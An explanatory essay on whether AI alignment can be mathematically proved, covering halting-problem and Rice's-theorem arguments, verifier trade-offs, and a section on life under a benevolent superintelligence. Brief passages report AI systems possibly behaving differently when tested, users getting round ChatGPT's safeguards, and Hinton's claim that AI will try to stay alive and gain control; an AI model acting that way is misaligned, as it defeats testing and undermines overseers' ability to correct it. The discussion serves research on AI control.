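# Whether advanced AI can be proved aligned, and what life as its "pets" would be like

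## The two questions and the terms they need

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in ways people intend or value. Most of it is trial and correction, in which developers train a system, test it and fix the problems they find. There is a growing literature on whether anyone could do better by proving mathematically that a very capable AI will act as people want. A second question is what human life would be like if such systems were beyond human control but kind, an outcome people often describe as humans becoming pets.

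A sorting program, which puts lists in order, could pass a million tests and still fail on a list nobody tried. A proof that the program is correct rules this out because it covers every possible list. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls this the difference between measurement and proof, and holds that people accept a sorting algorithm because it has been proved correct.

That slightly overstates how rigorous software engineering is. Tim Peters wrote the sorting program TimSort for the Python language in 2002, and it became the default in Python, Java and Android, on billions of devices, without any such proof. In 2013 two researchers at the Dutch institute CWI, de Gouw and de Boer, set out with colleagues to prove it correct, but failed because it had a bug. TimSort looks for stretches of a list that are already in order, notes their lengths and merges them as it goes.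 It sets aside very little memory for the lengths, because each stretch is supposed to be longer than the next two combined, in which case even an enormous list needs only a few dozen entries. But the program checked this rule only on the three most recent stretches, and earlier ones could break it. The researchers built a list in which they did, and it made TimSort crash.

For an AI, "every list" becomes every input the system could ever receive, and "in order" becomes something like "as people want". The weakness of testing seen with TimSort is greater here. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testers examined ChatGPT for several months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They add that an AI might detect features peculiar to the test environment and behave differently there, a problem that sorting programs don't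 present.

### What a formal guarantee needs

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the stated assumptions allow. It does not cover cases outside those assumptions. This kind of work is usually called formal verification, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as giving a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions".

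Such a guarantee requires a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do; a model of the system and of the world in which it acts; and a proof, based on that model, that the system meets the specification. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, write S for the system, E for its environment and Φ for the required property. The proof must show that S, running in E, satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. Dalrymple and colleagues call the mathematical description of the environment a world model. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system meets the specification.

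Sorting is about as easy a case as exists, and even there each ingredient can go wrong, including the specification. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues proved a fast sorting program correct against an eight-line specification in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*. One line requires that each entry be no greater than the next. Another requires that the output be a rearrangement of the input. Without that line, a program that overwrote every entry with zero would pass, because a row of zeros is in order. After the TimSort crash, the researchers repaired the program and proved that the repaired version could not crash in that way, but *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) notes that they had not proved that it sorts.

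The model of the system has to match the program that people run. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (2018) describes a Java version that still lacked the repair. The earlier proof was sound, but it was about a different program. The Java version had room for 49 stretches, and the researchers computed a list that needed 50.

A proof also depends on assumptions about the world in which the program runs. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) gives the example of a device driver, for which the world might be a model of the operating system. Beckert and colleagues assumed that the computer never runs out of memory, and they limited lists to just under 2³¹ entries. Their proof was long but manageable. About 900 lines of program needed some 2,500 lines of annotation, a million proof steps (4,000 of them by hand) and four months of one person's work. The proof also exposed a bug that kept the original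 program from ever finishing if the list contained the same value many times.

Every ingredient is harder to obtain for an AI. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that matter. The car's system contains learned parts that may keep changing as new data arrive, and nobody knows how to write down what makes a camera image show a human being. They advise writing the specification for the whole car, for example that it must keep a minimum distance from any object, without separately specifying the camera's part. This works for distance but less well for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, a case Dalrymple and colleagues discuss, because whether advice does harm depends on facts far outside the conversation, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

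Those authors also use a simple calculation to show how much a proof depends on the world model. If the proof covers n steps, and the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, the system meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, even if the proof itself has no errors.

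### Sound, complete and tractable

Verifiers differ in what they get wrong and how long they take. Suppose the specification is that a program must never delete a file, and programs can delete files only with the command `delete`. A checker reads a program's text and approves it only if that command does not appear.

This checker is sound, meaning that it never approves a program that breaks the specification. A complete verifier approves every program that meets the specification. This checker is not complete, because it rejects some harmless programs, such as one with the line "if 1 equals 2, delete everything", which will never delete anything. The checker is also tractable, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length n of its input, such as n or n³. Here the time grows in proportion to the length of the program.

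Other checkers make different trade-offs. One that approves every program is complete and very fast but useless. One that runs each program on every possible input and watches for deletions is both sound and complete if there are finitely many inputs and every run ends, but it is not tractable. Testing all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs to a program that reads two 32-bit numbers would take about 585 years at a billion runs a second, and each extra bit of input doubles the time.

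Soundness depends on the model. If the programming language lets a program assemble the word `delete` from separate letters while it runs, the assumption about the single command is false and the checker is not sound. The specification can also be at fault. If a program empties every file without deleting any, the checker correctly approves it, but the owner of the files has still lost their contents.

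An incomplete verifier is enough for someone who wants a guarantee about one particular system, as long as the verifier is sound and approves that system. Incompleteness means that it fails to approve some good systems. Agarwal defines the three properties in much the same way for AI, but the verdict is "aligned" instead of "never deletes a file". A system is aligned if it acts as the relevant people intend or value, and any theorem about alignment has to replace that description with a precise requirement.

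### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Writers who say that nobody can prove an AI aligned may mean any of these:

1. No method works for all systems.
2. No method works for this system.
3. No affordable method works.
4. Nobody can state precisely what to prove.

To say that no method works for all systems means that every proposed method fails on at least one system. Some methods may still work on a great many systems. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly for every input. The classic results of this kind are the undecidability of the halting problem and Rice's theorem. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) stress that the lack of a method for judging an arbitrary AI does not stop anyone from building a particular AI together with a proof that it is aligned.

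The claim that no method works for this system is stronger, and it makes sense only as a claim that a given set of axioms is not enough to prove the requirement for this system. For one fixed system the question has one correct answer, so either a procedure that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right about it, even if nobody knows which. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues for a similar limit on what a formal system can prove about individual cases, and the argument does not depend on computing power.

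Whether a question is decidable is separate from how much computation it takes to answer. Melo and colleagues consider a neural network whose input is L bits long. In principle one could check all 2^L inputs, which makes the question "decidable, though untractable". Claims about the computation required usually concern the worst case. Großmann (2026), who opposes the idea that alignment can have a final solution, grants in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

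The claim that nobody can state what to prove concerns the definition of alignment, not computation. Melo and colleagues assume a judge function, a program that returns true or false for each thing the AI does, and admit that defining it is the main difficulty in practice. Großmann thinks the difficulty is more fundamental, because human values conflict, change over time and may shift under the influence of AI. If he is right, a proof could still establish something narrower than alignment, such as that a system takes only actions from an approved list.

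Much of the literature conflates these. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He collects arguments that no general procedure exists, that the computation required is too great, that the physics a proof relies on may change, and that nobody can define "friendly". These arguments support four different claims, and together they do not prove any one of them. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says people use "impossible" to mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that." Yampolskiy says he wants the mathematical kind, but several of the passages he quotes are plainly the second kind, with phrases like "I very much doubt" and "I suspect".

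### From proof to dependence

The worry about proof is greatest for superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task. Rafizadeh's *What if superintelligence were to make the world a better place?* quotes a similar definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some people ask whether depending on a kind superintelligence is the best outcome left if nobody can guarantee control over one.

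Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is the best-known of them. According to Fortune (2025), he argued at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025 that capable AI systems will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, and that people should give up trying to dominate them. He said developers should instead give AI something like a mother's care for her child, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Contemporary Quotations' *Hinton and AI* quotes him calling this "the only good outcome". In 2026, he more modestly called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it's our mother*. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that an employee of a large AI laboratory told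 her he did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but could see no other option once superintelligence exists.

Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions of this future leave people little say over their own lives. The inference is also incomplete, because people might be able to control an AI without being able to prove it. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within a decade, and that better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. That improvement did not require certainty. People might also decline to build superintelligence, and Hinton has himself called for a ban on developing it. Finally, whatever prevents a proof that an AI will obey people will probably also prevent a proof that it will care for them.

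Benign dependence is a condition in which people live well because of AI systems they could not replace or overrule. Dependence on power grids doesn't qualify, because people can dismiss the managers and rebuild the grid. Hinton, quoted by TechCentral.ie, illustrates the difference by saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can’t fire your mother".

The pet outcome is a form of benign dependence in which AI systems care for people and also decide the limits of their lives. A dog may be healthy and loved while its owner decides where it goes and whether it breeds. The comparison is old, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* quotes the mathematician making it with dogs. Not all benign dependence goes that far. People might rely wholly on machines for food, medicine and defence and still choose their own work, homes and families, which is roughly how admirers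 read the Culture, the machine-run civilisation in Iain M. Banks' novels. Hinton's mothers could fit either description, depending on how much they let the children decide.

The evidence on the two questions varies in kind and strength. On proof, a theorem holds for every system that fits its assumptions, but leaves open whether a real AI fits them. A working system that has been proved safe refutes the claim that such proofs are always impossible, but it may show little about larger systems. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) finds that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle requirements about meaning. Tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out. On life with a kind AI, there are no theorems and, so far, no cases. Arguments about what a superintelligence would want can expose a bad inference, though nobody can yet check their conclusions against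 a real superintelligence. Domestic animals do depend on a more capable species, with the important difference that humans bred them for it. Banks' novels can illustrate what a good life under machine rule might look like and what people might dislike about it, but they are not evidence of how likely it is. Surveys and measurements of how people rely on AI today are the only direct observations available, and they concern systems that people can still switch off.

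## Computability proofs that no procedure can judge every program

The claim that no method works for all systems has the firmest proof of the four. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently found a question about computation that no procedure can answer in every case. The proofs about AI reuse their result, replacing the question of whether a program finishes with the question of whether it does harm.

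### The halting problem

The halting problem is to work out, given a program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This is often easy, as with a program that prints one line and ends, or one whose only instruction is to start again. But Turing proved that no single procedure gets the answer right for every program and every input. The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and uses it to build a program that the procedure gets wrong.

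1. Suppose that `halts(p, x)` always gives a correct answer about whether program p finishes on input x.
2. Write a program `contrary(p)` that takes the text of a program as its input and runs `halts(p, p)`, to find out whether p finishes when its input is its own text. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops forever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` answers yes, `contrary` loops forever, so the answer was wrong. If `halts` answers no, `contrary` stops, and the answer was wrong again.

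So `halts` fails in at least one case, and the supposition was false. The proof doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it applies equally to a procedure that uses an extremely capable AI, as long as that AI is itself a program.

If a program halts, running it will eventually show that it does. No procedure can eventually confirm every program that never halts without also wrongly confirming some that do. If one could, running it alongside the program itself and waiting for either to give a result would solve the halting problem.

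### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, carried this over to AI, and the journal version of 2021 got a lot of press attention. They start from a best case in which people have already written down, in a precise programming language, rules that would keep everyone from harm. All that remains is a procedure that says whether a given program, with a given input, will harm humans. They then consider this program, where T can be any program and I any input:

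```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I
    HarmHumans()
```

`HarmHumans is a routine that does something harmful and then ends. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone itself. `HaltHarm` therefore does harm if and only if T finishes on I. A procedure that could always tell whether `HaltHarm` does harm could also always tell whether T finishes, which is impossible.

The same argument applies to chatbots. Noetic Engines' *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) discusses the rule that a language model must never advocate violence. It describes a model that works through an arbitrary computation, printing a harmless sentence for each step and a sentence advocating violence if the computation ends. Checking whether this model ever breaks the rule therefore requires knowing whether the computation ends.

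Henry Gordon Rice had proved the general result in 1953. By Rice's theorem, a yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if it concerns what they do rather than how their text reads, and if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever delete a file, although a simple search can determine whether a program's text contains the word `delete`. The file checker described earlier avoids the theorem by answering the question about text, which is why it is incomplete. The theorem also assumes a programming language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.

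The proof resembles `HaltHarm`. It starts with a program that runs forever and does nothing visible, and any program q chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property in question. A new program silently runs T on I and then behaves like q. It therefore behaves like q if T finishes, and like the silent program if T never does. A procedure that can decide whether a program has the property can therefore decide whether T finishes.

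*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies Rice's theorem to alignment. Under its definition, an AI is aligned only if the judge function approves its output for every possible input. As long as the judge rejects at least one output and approves at least one for each input, both of Rice's conditions hold, and no verifier can correctly sort all AI systems into aligned and misaligned.

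For any proposed verifier, they also construct an AI that it misjudges. They start with an AI that the judge always approves of and change its behaviour on one input, where it now runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the AI gives an output that the judge rejects, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives one that the judge approves, so the verdict is wrong either way. A program can easily obtain its own code, for example by copying it from the computer's memory.

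The proof works however good the judge is, so an answer to Großmann's objection about human values would not make this problem go away.

### Which rules evidence can confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, studies a weaker requirement than a correct verdict on every program. An AI assistant writes small programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper may take as long as it needs and may never reach a verdict on some programs. Every verdict it does reach needs a certificate, meaning finite evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle considers three rules and finds that they fail in different ways.

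| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever of two secret memos the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

His example for the safe uses Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

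```
for n = 4, 6, 8, ...
    if n is not the sum of two primes:
        open the safe
```

This program will eventually open the safe if the conjecture is false, and anyone can then confirm the violation by rerunning it for the same number of steps. If the conjecture is true, the program is safe, but watching it run will never show this. Mathematicians have found no exception to the conjecture below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps, enough to cover the even numbers up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. The same kind of test caught a program built on the false claim that every square is below one million when it reached step 1,001.

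Certifying that the Goldbach program is safe would require a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, which is hard but may be possible. The theorem is about whether one rulebook can certify every safe program. Any computation can take the place of the program's search for an exception, so such a rulebook would also confirm, for every computation that never finishes, that it never finishes.

With the secret memos, compliance can't be confirmed for the same reason, since two reports that agree so far may differ later. Some violations can't be confirmed either, even by waiting for the reports to differ. A program might publish a zero at once when it receives the first memo, but with the second memo publish a zero only after some long computation finishes. If the computation never finishes, the missing zero reveals the secret, but an observer who sees only what the program publishes can't tell a missing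 zero from a late one. This result assumes that the observer ignores timing, and Pérez-Acle says that other definitions of secrecy would give different results. A leak is still easy to confirm when the two reports show different values in the same place.

No procedure can always confirm that a program breaks the rule about answering requests, and none can always confirm that a program follows it, either. A program that answers nothing until a computation finishes breaks the rule if the computation never finishes, which nobody can confirm in general. Checking requests one by one can't confirm compliance, because there is always another request. Pérez-Acle builds a program that answers request number n only if the computation has not finished within n steps, so it answers every request exactly when the computation runs forever.

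Evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record can show that it has been met and nothing the program does later can undo that. Pérez-Acle therefore advises people to write rules that a visible act can satisfy, such as publishing a signed statement before doing anything else. This is sensible for software permissions but helps less with alignment, because much of what people want from a powerful AI is that it never do certain things.

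A sound rulebook also fails to certify some safe programs that are at most about as long as the rulebook itself. For any such rulebook, one can write a program that searches for the rulebook's certificate that the program is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, it cannot contain that certificate, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers. No certifier approved its program, and none of the programs opened the safe within 100,000 steps.

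### Why a time limit doesn't make it cheap

Real programs run for a limited time. Whether a program opens the safe within its first T steps is decidable, because anyone can run it for T steps and watch. The other two rules are also decidable once they have a time limit and, for requests, a limit on how many to check.

Getting the answer may still take T steps. Pérez-Acle describes a program that runs the checker on its own code, with the limit T, then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". A checker that finishes well before step T is wrong about this program either way. A checker that is always right must therefore take roughly T steps on it, so in the worst case reading the code is no faster than running it in a sealed environment.

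A short program can contain a huge time limit. The number 2¹⁰⁰ takes only about 100 bits to write down, but running a program for that many steps is impractical, even though it would eventually give an answer.

Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs written to contradict them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the limit, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation and one that flipped a coin. The eighth ran the program for the full limit and was right every time.

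Finite memory makes it possible in principle to judge every program on a real computer, which is why people sometimes object that undecidability is irrelevant, but the time and memory needed can be enormous. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has not opened the safe after 2ᵐ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same steps forever, so it never will. But with only 300 bits of memory this takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and an always-correct checker has no substantially faster way to judge some programs. Such a checker also needs more memory than the programs it judges. Melo and colleagues likewise conclude that checking one computer requires a much larger one, and that checking the larger one requires one larger still. Agarwal's trilemma is also about how much computation checking requires.

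### What random programs show

Programs that run their own verifier to contradict it are contrived. To find out how often problems arise in programs not built this way, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, meaning they opened the safe at some point. His test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the safe was still shut.

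A test of 8 steps caught every unsafe program of 4 instructions but wrongly passed 30.2 per cent of those with 24 instructions, the longest in the sample. At that length, a test of 16 steps passed 2.9 per cent and a test of 32 steps passed 0.2 per cent. A test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

However long they ran, tests for the secret memos wrongly rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. The rejected programs published the same endless report in both cases but at different speeds, so one copy was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

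These results suggest that undecidability does not make ordinary programs mysterious, because most random programs that are going to misbehave do so almost at once. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

The figures are not failure rates for AI systems, as he warns. His programs are tiny, and sampling them differently would give different rates. The error of any fixed test also grew as programs got longer. He left out programs whose behaviour he could not establish, which probably include the hardest cases. Most importantly, his programs were drawn at random, whereas developers select AI systems for doing well, often on tests similar to those meant to reveal problems. This selection could favour a system that behaves differently under test. The contrived programs may be a better model of such a system than the random ones, even though nobody wrote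 it to contradict a particular verifier.

### From every program to one AI

Several writers conclude directly from these theorems that nobody can make an advanced AI safe. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the halting problem and other limits together prove containment impossible. Her argument from computation relies on the work of Alfonseca and colleagues. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Noetic Engines calls the impossibility of even simple forms of alignment a mathematical fact, but adds that most researchers aim only to reduce the risk of bad behaviour and that this is worth doing.

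Yampolskiy has collected such results for years. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sort dozens of them into five groups by the cause of the impossibility: limits of deduction, limits of learning from finite experience, loss of information, trade-offs between goals, and lack of computing power. They conclude that the results on deduction, which include Rice's theorem, rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. Their table lists Rice's theorem and the undecidability of halting as proved, but marks Yampolskiy's result that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". They also acknowledge that some of the theorems are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

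Although no procedure can judge every program, it doesn't follow that a particular AI can't be judged. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, explains why with the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and ends. Anyone can predict what this program will do. Rice's theorem allows this because it rules out only a procedure that works for every program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

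One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples now supports their critics. The researchers compare containment with the study of busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many marks as possible on a blank tape before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, and when they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, announced that it had settled every five-state program with a computer-checked proof, though the general question remains undecidable.

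Alfonseca and colleagues knew that a proof about all programs does not automatically apply to any one program. To apply it to a superintelligence, they assume that the system must be able to run any program on any input, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They infer that nobody can decide whether it will do harm. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. People with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, and this does not make them unpredictable in principle.

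The inference fails even if one grants the assumption. A system may be able to run any program without any of those programs being able to trigger the harmful operation. In `HaltHarm`, for example, T can be any program and is harmless only because it runs sealed off from the world. If the superintelligence instead carries out every program it receives, including harmful operations, no procedure can predict its behaviour on every input. But it is easy to show that such a system is unsafe, since somebody could give it a program that consists only of the harmful operation. The difficult cases are systems that run some programs, refuse others and have some access to the world. Whether such a system can be proved safe depends on how its builders designed it.

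CSER's reply removes only the mathematical objection. CSER does not claim that such a design would be easy, and it grants that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees, which it considers a potentially great source of risk.

### Building systems that fit the proof

Melo and colleagues draw a constructive conclusion from the same theorem. Developers could start with components and operations already proved to have the required property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than build an AI first and then try to verify it. This yields infinitely many systems, each with a proof that it has the property. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI follow the same approach.

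In their simplest example, a standard neural network always halts because it has finitely many layers, and each performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. Showing this doesn't require analysing what the network has learned.

A filter can do the same for other properties. A judge function checks each output before it leaves the system, and if it rejects one, the system instead sends a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. The combined system then always meets the requirement, as long as the network and the judge always finish. For example, a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat might return 1.3, but clipping every result to the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability. The filter takes extra computing time and can make the system less useful, and someone still has to write the judge for anything like human values.

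The guarantee is weaker for an AI agent, which calls the same network repeatedly and acts on each result. Melo and colleagues point out that the agent may never finish even if every call does. A judge that approves individual outputs has also not approved the whole sequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that some combinations of individually safe queries are unsafe. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to stop. The limit they suggest as tractable, on the order of 2⁸⁰ steps, would still take about 38 million years to reach at a billion steps a second. They are clear that forcing a system to stop only makes it decidable whether the system is aligned, and does not make it aligned.

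Linux routinely uses a verifier of this kind. Users can load small programs into its kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake could be very damaging. Every such program first goes through the verifier, as *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes. According to *eBPF verifier*, in the Linux kernel documentation, the verifier follows the possible paths through the program and simulates each instruction, tracking the values that each storage location could hold. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier records that the number is at least 9 on one path and at most 8 on the other. It can then check that the program never reads outside the memory it is allowed to use. To save time, it skips a path if an earlier check already covers it.

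Like the file checker, the kernel verifier is incomplete. It admits only programs it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no verifier can do better in general. A gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. It may admit or refuse any program in between.

Even so, Linux does not rely on the verifier alone. *eBPF Documentation* describes it as one of several layers of protection, and by default only users with special privileges may load these programs. The verifier's specification, which covers things like memory use, is also far narrower than alignment.

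### What the restriction costs

Alfonseca and colleagues also anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, for instance in train scheduling, but argue that people want superintelligence for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, which a restricted system could not handle. They do not prove that it could not, and the difficulty of these problems does not show that solving them requires an unrestricted program.

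Pérez-Acle's small experiments give some idea of how many acceptable programs a cautious check rejects. In one, he tested very small abstract machines with a crude rule that approved only those containing no forbidden operation. The rule admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For a similar secrecy rule, which allowed no publication at all, the share fell from 35.3 to 10.9 per cent. Better methods reject fewer. When he ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, sound methods settled the safety of 98.2 per cent without a mistake, but for secrecy they settled only 42.6 per cent of the programs whose status he could establish.

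In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know". It is trusted if some group of people assume, for whatever reason, that it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. An accurate, trusted system must therefore fail to solve at least one such case.

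In its simplest form, the proof starts with a system A that judges whether programs always finish. It then constructs a program G that runs A on G's own code, loops forever if A answers "finishes", and otherwise stops. An accurate A never answers "finishes" for G, because that answer would be wrong, and so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove that G finishes, but A cannot. The result extends to whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always finishes and does not enter such a state itself. Training an improved system to handle G helps only temporarily, because a new G can be constructed for the improved system.

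The theorem is correct, but it only weakly supports the claim that safety requires giving up generality. The definition of human-level reasoning disqualifies a system for a single failure. An AI that designed excellent vaccines and never made a mistake would fall short because it had to say "don't know" about G. Panigrahy and Sharan say that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and they do not claim that human reasoning is superior. People have similar blind spots. For example, Ann cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Ann will never assert this sentence", but friends who know that she never says anything false can see that it is true.

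*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* observes that tasks very often do not need the most intelligent system available. It gives the example of a future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver but poses a negligible risk of escaping control, because it can do little else. A narrower system is enough for such tasks, but Alfonseca and colleagues are interested in the problems that people would build a general system to solve.

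A general system might also write new programs in its work, which brings back the problem of judging arbitrary programs even if the system's own code is restricted. Pérez-Acle studies this situation. A verifier like the one in Linux could check each program before the AI's computers run it, and allow only those it can prove safe. The theorems permit this, setting aside systems that rewrite themselves. They imply that such a verifier will refuse some harmless programs, but experiments on machines with five states cannot show how many of the refused programs an AI would need in order to stop an epidemic.

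## Proofs about limited computing time and limited testing

Real computers have finite memory, so verifying an AI system is decidable in principle, as it is for Pérez-Acle's programs with a time limit, but it can take too much computation. Agarwal accepts this for today's language models, which read a limited amount of text at a time and store numbers with limited precision. Testing every input is infeasible, since a model that reads only 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs. A useful verifier needs a shortcut, and several theorems limit how good the shortcuts can be.

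### Why checking a network can be slow

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard the solution is to find. An example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each letter makes a formula like "(a or b) and (not a or c)" true. Checking one choice is quick, but a formula with 100 letters has 2¹⁰⁰ choices. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists think none exists. This conjecture, written P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

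Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, as Agarwal reports, that it is also NP-complete to determine whether a simple neural network breaks a rule on some input. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such units can compute logical operations, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" is 1 − a, and "a or b or c" is 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which is 0 only if a, b and c are all 0. Another unit can then add up the values of k such clauses, subtract k − 1 and output 1 only if every clause is 1.

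Anyone can therefore turn a formula into a network that outputs 1 exactly when its inputs satisfy the formula. A few extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1. If the specification forbids an output of 1, the network violates it if and only if the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that was always right and fast would therefore solve satisfiability fast too.

This result is about worst-case networks. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with very many letters, because the formulas that come up in chip design are usually far from the hardest. The theorem doesn't establish whether trained networks are similarly manageable.

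Language models use a more complicated design called the transformer, in which each position in a text can draw on information from other positions. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified version in which each position draws on exactly one other, the one with the highest score. They consider the problem of determining whether a given transformer accepts any text. If accepting a text stands for doing something forbidden, the transformer is safe exactly when it accepts none.

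They prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory exponential in the size of the input. This makes it much harder than an NP-complete problem. Theorists have proved, not just conjectured, that no polynomial-time method can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem.

The proof relies on small transformers that accept only enormously long texts. Such a text can list the numbers 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, each followed by a symbol and a separator. A transformer can check the list if each separator draws on the previous one and compares the two numbers. Bergsträßer and colleagues put many such lists one after another, like the rows of a grid, and let each symbol also draw on the latest earlier position with the same number, which is the cell in the row before. The transformer can then check the step-by-step record of a very long computation.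 For each n, they construct a transformer whose size grows only polynomially with n, but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For n = 9 this is about 10¹⁵⁴, whereas the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

No deployed model reads a text that long. If a model can read at most L symbols, anyone can confirm a violation by running the model once on the text that causes it, so the search for violations is in NP again. An agent that saves notes in files and reads them later can get around this limit, so the harder problem may matter more for agents. The theorem also doesn't cover the kind of attention used in most commercial models, which blends information from many positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for types of transformer that cannot encode such large counters, since these might be easier to verify.

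### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines the computing time needed for checking with the limits of testing. Under her trilemma, no verifier of AI alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once, although any two are possible, as with the file checkers described earlier. For example, an exact solver for simple networks is sound and complete but may need exponential time.

She tried a sound and fast method, interval bound propagation, on a network with two inputs and 32 units in its middle layer. The rule required an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square of inputs. The method works out the lowest and highest possible values for each unit, layer by layer, but these bounds are imprecise. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, the method puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. It certified the rule for regions of up to 49 per cent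 of the square, but was inconclusive for regions of 64 per cent or more.

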